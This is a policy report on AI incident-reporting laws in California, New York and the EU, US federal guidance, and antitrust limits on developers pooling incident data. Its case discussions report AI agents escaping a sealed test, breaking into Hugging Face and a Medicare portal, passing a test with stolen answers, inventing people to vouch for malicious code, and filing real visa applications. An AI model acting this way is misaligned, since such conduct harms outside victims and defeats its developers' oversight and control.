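Both laws require all frontier developers to report incidents, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with less revenue could therefore train a model big enough to bring it under the laws, conceal an incident, and face no fine under either penalty clause.

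### The two European duties

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat filing one as an admission of wrongdoing.

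The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must also supply a root-cause analysis, which neither California nor New York requires.

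Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems will have to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). They will usually have 15 days to report, but only 10 if someone dies and 2 for the most serious incidents, and they can send an incomplete report first, according to the practical guide *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

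A "serious incident" under the Act is one that directly or indirectly causes a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition is far broader than the American one because a serious injury to one person is enough, and the model does not have to evade anyone's control. It is also vaguer, and DLA Piper (2025) reports that companies have criticised the Act for leaving many of the definition's terms unexplained.

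| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 55 | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 to 15 days |
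| Contents | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, link to internal use | Same as California | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | First report can be incomplete, with details to follow |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority |
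| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by member states |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| What rivals must receive | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

No official count of reports is public yet. California's annual summaries are due starting January 1, 2027, and New York's start a year later. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition, so California's first summary may be almost empty.

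### Did the Hugging Face breach have to be reported?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a sealed test, broke into another company and stole data. Arnold and Llerena reviewed the American definition of a reportable incident soon afterwards and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it.

| Part of the definition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Death or injury (weights and loss-of-control categories) | Nobody was hurt | No |
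| Catastrophic harm | Financial harm was limited | No |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers | Arguable |
| Outside a test meant to elicit the behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking on set tasks, and had not planned for an attack on a real company | Arguably yes |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents showed strong hacking ability, but the harm was far from catastrophic | Doubtful |

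The breach could qualify only under the deception category, and only if it met all three of its parts. Whether the agents deceived OpenAI depends on what counts as deception by a machine. They may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and the public accounts in July did not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

Even moderate doubts about each part can make it unlikely that an incident meets all three. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company's lawyer puts the chances of meeting the three parts at 60%, 80% and 30%. If those judgments are independent, the chance of meeting all three is only about 14%. A real company would face the same problem and have to decide whether to report within days, often before its engineers understood what had happened. Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of a report is to produce that understanding.

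One could reasonably argue that the breach did show materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded the developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of that risk, though not at the scale the definition requires. A model that finds a previously unknown software flaw, escapes through it and attacks a company of its own choosing might do far more damage if its target were a hospital network or a bank. Arnold and Llerena answer that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm, so a reading this broad could make the requirement nearly meaningless.

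California officials took the narrower view and said the incident did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. No court has ruled on the question, but a developer with a similar incident now has good reason to think the law does not require a report.

The case for a reporting duty is stronger under European law, though still disputed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the breach, but warn that future incidents may fall outside the Act. Fischer and Presta consider even the Hugging Face case unclear, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the harm to property was arguably not serious. The Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the code of practice sets a deadline for reporting them, but neither the statement nor the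 code has the legal force of the Act.

OpenAI informed the AI Office anyway. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The EU is the only one of these jurisdictions known to have used its reporting rules to demand more information about the breach. The investigation may settle whether developers must report break-ins of this kind.

A clear duty to report would not have made the news public any sooner. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20 and issued a public statement on July 21. The deadline to report would have been July 23 under New York's 72-hour rule, had that law been in force, July 25 under the code of practice's five-day rule, and August 4 under California's 15-day rule. OpenAI's statement also contained more than a state report has to.

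Such a report could leave out answers that engineers at other companies would want. Arnold and Llerena list several of these unanswered questions, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what pressure the task put on the agents, and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, which it had in late May.

Other incidents from 2026 fit the state definition even less well. In perhaps the clearest deception of the summer, an agent in the UK institute's test invented people to vouch for its malicious code. But it was deceiving a software project's maintainers, and the state laws cover only deception of the model's developer. As an outside tester, the institute would also have had no duty to report the incident, although California and New York let any member of the public report one.

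Neither state law requires a developer to notify the victim of a critical safety incident. Victims may not notice a break-in, and developers can be slow to tell them. Fischer and Presta describe how an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

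### What the US government asks for

No federal law clearly requires developers to report these incidents, according to Fischer and Presta. But after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications in October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to "immediately disclose" any such incident and repair the damage without delay. Days later it assigned Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, to design a reporting process, as Hoefer describes.

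No statute backs the demand, so it relies on the government's influence over the companies, which is considerable. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a White House accord in September committing them to several layers of controls and audits. But a company that disagreed about what "immediately" means or which incidents count would not obviously be breaking any law.

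The voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA published the same month is more precise. It covers control incidents, in which an agent breaks through its operator's limits or oversight by "uninstructed" actions, meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed them. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so."

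They distinguish both from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident, as the Hugging Face breach was. The table applies the state definition and the federal guidance to real and hypothetical events.

| Event | State critical safety incident? | Federal control incident? |
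|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Probably not | Yes |
| Anthropic's model files real visa applications instead of practice ones | No | Yes |
| An engineer finds an open internet connection in a test before any agent uses it | No | No, but it could be a near miss |
| Hidden instructions on a web page make an agent leak a customer list | No | No, because an attacker directed the agent |
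| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No | No, though it is a cybersecurity incident |

The incident with the hidden web page would be among the most useful to share, because competitors' agents might soon read the same page. The guidance covers only agents that break their limits on their own, so it leaves this incident out. The task force's demand also covers hacks and jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

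The guidance divides its ten practices into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Hoefer notes that it recommends that developers keep tamper-resistant logs, find root causes, write after-action reports and strengthen their controls before restarting an agent. It also provides channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies. A developer that followed the guidance would produce much better evidence than the state laws require, but developers can ignore it without penalty.

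Federal guidance could still become binding through state law. California and New York both let their agencies accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of their own reporting rules if its standards are at least equivalent. A developer that chooses to follow the federal standards and then fails to do so breaks state law. New York would require copies of the federal reports. California would not, so its annual summary could omit incidents that developers had reported only to the federal government.

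Congress has considered going further. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes reporting of serious incidents and independent evaluation of models, according to RadarFirst, a company that sells incident-management software. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news outlet Transformer in December 2026, compares Trahan's revised version of the bill with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of a failure without waiting for a report.

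None of the three proposals was law in early December. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, so even if one passed, developers could still have to report to several governments.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief is the most direct response to the gaps that the Hugging Face breach exposed. It makes seven recommendations for US state and EU reporting rules.

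| Recommendation | What it would change |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Three of the four state categories now require actual harm |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Most of the known incidents of summer 2026 happened during tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | METR could investigate OpenAI only because OpenAI agreed |
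| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | The California and New York laws do not require developers to keep an agent's logs |
| Pilot safe harbors for candid, early reports | A frank report can now help an opponent in court |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry | State reports need not mention a fix, and no law sends the lesson to rivals |

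The recommendation on training and internal use would have a limited effect in California. SB 53 already covers a developer's internal use of its models, and its reporting form must include a question about that use. The law exempts deception only when it occurs in a test meant to elicit deception. Most test incidents stay out of the reports because the law requires harm or increased catastrophic risk, so including tests without also including near misses would accomplish little.

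Better attribution could help developers detect incidents sooner, which a reporting deadline cannot do. If agents carried a reliable mark of who was running them, a victim could contact the developer at once. But an agent that broke its limits might also remove or fake the mark, so developers would still need to monitor their own systems.

Sharing lessons is the only recommendation that would directly create something like a shared pool of incident data, and it depends on the others. A regulator can't pass on a near miss that nobody reported, or explain a failure whose logs the developer has deleted. OpenAI's early warning signs in May, for example, could have reached Anthropic through a regulator only if the law had covered near misses in testing.

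### The case against wider duties

Broader reporting duties would create more paperwork, although the amount depends on their design. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers send a brief notice while engineers are still containing an incident, and provide details later. For less urgent matters they favour periodic reports, which METR has argued would save time and remove a reason to rush risk assessments just before a model's release. Arnold and Llerena would also require only a light report for a wide range of events, and a demanding one for the worst.

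Officials also have to read the reports they receive. If developers reported 10 serious incidents a year and near misses outnumbered them by 300 to 1, the highest ratio Wei and Heim cite, there would be 3,000 near misses. Reading them at the speed NHTSA expects for crash reports would take about 2,060 hours a year, or roughly one full-time employee. But a record of an agent working for several hours is harder to follow than a crash form. If each report took two working days, the total would be 48,000 hours a year, or about 25 full-time employees.

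Employing even 25 people would cost little compared with what frontier developers spend, and New York's law already makes large developers pay for the office that enforces it. The more serious danger is that analysts would miss the important reports. Near Reagan Airport, 90 relevant warnings were scattered among more than 172,000 reports about the surrounding airspace. A vague duty to report anything unusual could create the same problem for AI regulators. The Frontier Model Forum would avoid this by requiring reports only above a clear threshold, but a threshold that excludes the Hugging Face breach is too high for learning from incidents like it.

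The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to report failures found in testing could discourage testing, since each additional test would be a legal risk. A developer that runs fewer or easier tests will discover fewer failures, and every existing reporting deadline depends in some way on what the developer knows. The minimum standard for risk assessments that Arnold and Llerena suggest would limit how far a developer could cut back on testing.

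California has adopted only part of that remedy. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, including from internal use, and they can be fined for not following it. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk, normally every three months. But the law sets few requirements for how thorough an assessment must be, so a company could commit to very little testing in its framework and still comply. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). This may work better, because an auditor could at least ask why a company had found nothing.

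Any rule would leave developers some incentive to avoid testing. That incentive is still a weak argument for the present definitions, because a developer that wants to avoid embarrassment already has reason not to search for incidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing tests it had already run. A duty to review old records would be harder to evade by running fewer new tests.

### Whether any of these laws requires pooling

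None of these laws or guidelines requires developers to pool incident data. They require or encourage developers to notify governments, which the Frontier Model Forum calls incident reporting and distinguishes from an exchange for collective learning. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning for the authorities and accountability for providers as the main purposes of the high-risk rules. Reports made for these purposes might also help competitors avoid the same failure, but only if officials chose to pass the information on.

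State law makes it difficult to share incident reports with other AI developers. California's agencies may send the reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, while New York's office may send them to other government bodies. Neither list includes AI developers, and both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. California has stricter rules for summaries of internal risk assessments, which only staff who need the information may see. Arnold and Llerena think governments should be able to warn the public and other potentially vulnerable companies where confidentiality allows.

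The annual summaries come closest to sharing lessons, but they will be anonymous and combined, and California's will be limited to incidents that met the law's definition of a critical safety incident. If officials receive one report or none, they will have nothing to combine. New York's summary could be more useful because its office may add any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety and may recommend changes to the law. California also plans to review some of its definitions each year, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

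Fairly modest amendments could turn state reporting into pooling among developers. Legislators could extend the reporting duty to near misses, ask for causes and fixes, and instruct the agency to send every frontier developer a de-identified warning within a few weeks. Federal officials have left the question open. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and lists sharing incident information among areas for future work.

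## The Frontier Model Forum's exchange and the antitrust barrier

No law requires AI developers to pool incident data, but six of the largest already exchange some safety information under an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that wants near-miss reporting to be voluntary. The Forum's director says antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, limits what its members can discuss. If so, anyone who wanted to require pooling would also have to deal with antitrust law.

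### What the members exchange

All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the agreement in March 2025, after the Forum spent about a year defining its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines three categories of information that members can exchange. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

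| Category | What it covers | Something a member might share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functions | A prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safeguards |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission | The methods of a group trying to steal a model |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | A test in which a model hacked a network without help |

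A company that receives information can use it only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing its own models, improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. An engineer at Meta could use a jailbreak that Google shared to find the same weakness in Meta's model, but not to make the model more attractive to customers in unrelated ways.

*FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 progress update from the Frontier Model Forum, reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. In May, the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms." Results like these would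 best support pooling, but the Forum did not name any of the improvements or publish how much each company contributed. Outsiders can't tell whether all six share freely or one or two supply nearly everything.

The agreement also isn't designed to collect a record of incidents. A contractor accidentally leaving an internet connection open during a test is not clearly a flaw in the model, an outside threat or a dangerous capability. Yet this fault led to the break-ins in Irregular's tests, which involved four of the Forum's six members. Members may have discussed those incidents privately through the Forum, but the publicly known warnings came through other channels.

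Many developers are outside the exchange. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, and neither is any startup or smaller company. The membership list includes no Chinese developers. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. That would at first leave out many smaller developers, which probably have the most to gain from pooling information.

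### What the members have not discussed

In June 2026 the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified to a House subcommittee about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale without permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had announced in April that they would share information about the practice through the Forum, according to FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank.

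Chris Meserole said the Frontier Model Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and members had not discussed how to counter it at all (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He also asked for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

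This is good evidence that legal caution limits the Forum's conversations, but distillation raises harder antitrust questions than most incident data does. To counter distillation, developers might agree to cut off the same customers or hold back their newest models, and both kinds of agreement are suspect under antitrust law. A developer can tell its rivals how an agent escaped from a test without asking them to do either.

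Just Security argues that the problem is wider. It reports that employees of leading developers often say, in off-the-record meetings, that their companies' lawyers discourage collaboration because of antitrust risk. A researcher who finds a flaw that might affect a rival's model needs a lawyer to analyse the contact before calling anyone there. The article's writers helped develop the proposal behind a bill described below, so they have a stake in the argument, and nobody outside those meetings can check what the employees said. Still, the account is plausible, since a company lawyer is more likely to be blamed for a lawsuit than credited for a useful phone call.

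### Failures, prices and delays

The main US law on agreements between competitors is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade." Section 1 requires an agreement, so a company acting alone can't violate it. Almost any business contract restrains someone's trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints.

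*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes two main tests that courts apply to agreements between companies. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal per se, which means a court condemns them without asking whether they did any harm in the particular case. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which compares the harm to competition with the benefits. Typically, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can then show that it also benefited competition, for example by producing a better product, and the plaintiff can reply that the companies could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way.

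| What competitors do | Example | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange failure data | A developer tells three others that its agent attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target, and each checks its own tests | Rule of reason, with little risk if they share nothing else |
| Exchange price data | Landlords give private rent data to the same software, which recommends what each should charge | Serious risk, and illegal per se if they agree on rents |
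| Agree on a delay | Three developers agree that none will release a new model before spring | Serious risk, and possibly illegal per se as a limit on output |

The landlord example comes from the government's case against RealPage, a company that sells rent-setting software. In the third quarter of 2026, the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in that case, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), while a court let a group of states continue with their own claims.

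Sharing information about failures need not reduce competition the way sharing prices can. A landlord who knows what the building next door charges can avoid undercutting it, so tenants pay more. A developer who knows how a rival's agent failed can make its own agent safer for customers while the two companies continue to compete.

Incident data can contain commercial information. If a developer reports that "our next model, due in March" escaped from a test, its rivals learn the release date as well as the safety lesson. Whoever manages a pool of incident data would therefore need to remove release plans, costs, customer names and anything that identifies the developer.

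Agreements to delay development are much harder to defend. Felstead discusses a scheme in which developers would tell one another when a model failed a safety threshold, and all would stop developing similar models until they could manage the risk. Such an agreement might be among the most useful things they could do together, but a court could see it as competitors agreeing to produce less.

The developers could not defend the delay just by saying that it made people safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society's ethics code barred engineers from competing for work on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings, but the Court held that companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who exchange failure data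 can argue that this improves their products, a benefit the rule of reason recognises, but if they agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous, their defence would be much closer to the engineers'.

The potential damages help explain why lawyers worry even about low risks. People who win private antitrust cases can recover three times their losses, so if customers proved that an illegal agreement had cost them $200 million, the companies could owe $600 million. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act can reduce this to the actual $200 million for joint research that companies have reported to the government, and it guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason. But the Act excludes agreements to restrict output, and according to Just Security, its notification process rarely suits quick, informal contact between researchers.

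### The missing guidelines

For 24 years, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust agencies, offered companies guidelines on collaborating with competitors. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the case law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

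The DOJ and FTC began asking the public about new guidelines on February 23, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). They were still working on the guidelines in July, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) noted. In November, antitrust experts whom the Chamber consulted were still calling for guidance on AI safety, so the agencies had apparently not yet provided it.

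The withdrawal probably matters less to the Forum than it might seem. The old guidelines did not mention AI, and their general "safety zone" covered only collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The Forum's six members would almost certainly exceed that. They could have relied on the guidelines' reasoning, but not on the safety zone's promise that the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration.

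Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Just Security objects that these reviews often take months. That delay is too long for a researcher who has just found a dangerous flaw, but it would be tolerable for a permanent pool, which needs to settle its rules only once.

### What a mandate would change

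A developer that sends a required report to a regulator is obeying the law, not making an agreement with a rival. If the regulator then removes the sensitive details and warns every other developer, there is still no agreement, because each company decides separately how to respond. Requiring developers to report through government would therefore avoid most of the antitrust risk of a voluntary pool.

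The risk returns if the developers meet to discuss the reports they have received. Suppose the pooled reports show that agents with web browsers are leaking passwords. At a meeting of four companies, one manager remarks that nobody sensible would release another browser agent before autumn. Nobody replies, and all four companies postpone their releases. Each may have decided alone because the reports were alarming. But courts can infer an agreement from behaviour and circumstances, and a customer who sued would cite that meeting as evidence. The companies' duty to report leaked passwords would not exempt a conversation about release dates from antitrust law.

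The organisers could reduce this risk by sending most lessons in writing, inviting safety engineers instead of product managers, and having an antitrust lawyer at every meeting. A neutral operator could also do the data analysis, as MITRE does for carmakers. If the reports showed that a whole type of system was too dangerous to release, a regulator with the legal power to order a delay should do so, because the companies would then not need to negotiate one.

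States might also be able to protect developers from antitrust liability. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that states can let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long accepted that this law does not reach private conduct that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. A state could therefore require developers to pool data on near misses, with state officials overseeing the exchange. Authorising the exchange without actually supervising it would not protect developers.

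A mandate could also reduce the risk that large developers unfairly exclude smaller ones from a data-sharing pool. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news-sharing cooperative, because its rules let members keep their own competitors out. If a pool became important for making safe products, smaller developers that were excluded might bring a similar complaint. A law that gave every developer access would remove the reason for the complaint.

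The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part in an exchange can trigger a duty to report to regulators. A developer might avoid hearing about a rival's fault if learning of it started a legal deadline. Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by having warnings sent to every developer automatically, so that none could avoid them by staying away from meetings.

### How carmakers used joint research to slow progress

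In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest US carmakers (General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors) and their trade association over their joint work on equipment to reduce smog. The companies had been cooperating on the equipment since the 1950s, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on it without royalties. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*, the department alleged that they had also agreed not to compete over the equipment, and to install it only on dates they all accepted.

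One device returned gases that leaked from the engine so that the engine could burn them. According to the complaint, the companies could have installed it on 1962 models nationwide, and some were willing to, but they agreed to wait until 1963 outside California. The department also alleged that in early 1964 they agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by independent manufacturers, and the carmakers fitted exhaust controls to their 1966 models, a year earlier than they had allegedly planned.

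The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so the allegations never went to trial. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution-control equipment and restricted their exchange of confidential technical information about it. They also had to license the shared patents to others without royalties.

Sharing the patents may have weakened competition even without the alleged delays, because a carmaker would have to give its rivals any better device it invented and would receive theirs even if it invented nothing. AI developers would be similarly tempted to look less hard for failures if they expected to learn of them from a pool. But an AI pool could share the failures and leave each company to develop its own remedy, which would preserve more of the incentive to outdo rivals.

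The California episode also shows why regulators need technical advice from people outside the industry's group. Because independent manufacturers had built controls, the state learned that earlier adoption was possible. If only the developers' employees understood the data in an AI pool, officials would find it hard to challenge a joint claim that a fault would take two years to fix. Independent researchers with access to the pool could challenge such a claim.

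### The cybersecurity law of 2015

Antitrust fears also discouraged companies from warning one another about hackers. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC noted that lawyers had advised some companies against sharing such information with competitors. The agencies said that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing." They reasoned that details of an attack are usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

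The agencies' statement could not stop a customer or competitor from suing. In December 2015, 20 months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the exemption may not have greatly changed what was legal, but it made the rules much clearer.

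There is less evidence that it produced a good supply of data. The best-documented channel is Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security runs to pass technical indicators of attacks, such as the internet addresses attackers use, between companies and government. In 2024 the department's inspector general reported that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Most of that drop came from one federal agency that stopped contributing. Earlier reviews had found that many indicators came with too little context for recipients to act on them.

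These figures don't measure the antitrust exemption's effect directly, because companies also exchange warnings privately and through industry groups, which publish no comparable totals. The bill's sponsors say the 2015 law has enabled sharing for a decade, and it may well have helped those groups. But the government system shows that legal protection doesn't guarantee useful reports. It also shows that a pool can be fragile when one member supplies most of the data, which could easily happen with only a handful of frontier developers.

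The Act's protection has also become unreliable. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, and it lapsed until Congress revived it that November. An extension passed in early 2026 ran only to September 30 of that year, so any protection after that date depends on a further extension. ArcaMax, a news site, reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal, and that a draft AI bill would extend the Act through fiscal year 2035. Companies can't build a permanent exchange with much confidence on an exemption that Congress keeps renewing for a few months at a time.

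Even when it is in force, the Act is poorly suited to AI incidents. It would probably cover a warning that hackers were attacking a developer's servers, but it is much less clear whether it would cover a report that the developer's own agent had disobeyed instructions with no outsider involved.

### The collaboration bill of July 2026

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a similar exemption for AI. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would cover six kinds of risk:

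- theft or misuse of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including distillation, in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself, or other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
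- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of those four countries

The risks can arise during training and testing as well as after release, and they need not have caused any injury. An agent's escape from a sealed test would probably qualify as a loss of control, although it may fall outside the state reporting laws. A chatbot that flatters its users or encourages self-harm probably would not qualify, so the exemption would be of little use to developers sharing data on ordinary product failures.

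The bill would protect both exchanges of information and agreements to delay or limit AI, but under somewhat different conditions.

| | Exchanging information | Agreeing to delay or limit AI |
|---|---|---|
| Required purpose | Exclusively to address a covered risk | Exclusively to reduce covered risks |
| Who must prove purpose and good faith | The companies | The companies |
| Notice to the Justice Department | None | Written notice beforehand |
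| Government approval | None | None |
| Express exclusion of price-fixing, market division and boycotts | Yes | No |
| Can the Attorney General seek a court order to stop it? | Yes | Yes |

"Exclusively" means that no more than an insubstantial part of the action can have another purpose. The companies would have to prove that their action more likely than not met this test. A company that receives information must also use it for security and have reasonable internal controls against other uses. Even if the companies prove their case, a court could stop them if the Attorney General showed that their cooperation would probably increase the covered risks overall.

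These safeguards are serious, but they make the exemption less certain. Stopping distillation, for instance, protects a developer's revenue as well as national security, so a competitor's lawyer could argue that the commercial purpose was more than insubstantial. A cautious in-house lawyer might still hesitate, because the company could have to prove its motives in court years later.

The bill's safeguards on delay have gaps. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department, but they could begin a delay without waiting for an answer, and the bill doesn't limit how long it could last. The notices would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers and smaller competitors might never see them. The bill expressly excludes price-fixing and boycotts only in its provision on sharing information. A delay intended to raise prices would still fail the purpose test, but someone would have to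 discover and challenge it.

The bill has support from both parties, and its endorsers include Google, the Software & Information Industry Association and several AI safety groups, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the Senate version as awaiting action in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the House version went to the House Judiciary Committee. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, at least for a time. No exemption for AI has become law, and the July bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

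### How much does antitrust law explain?

The exemption became more controversial in the autumn, when the leading developers called for a slowdown. AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term means making it harder for competitors to catch up. FTC chair Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and freedom from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

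The experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an exemption too, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications." The Chamber is a business lobby and published their answers anonymously, but it describes the panel as politically diverse. It asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI, not about exchanging failure data.

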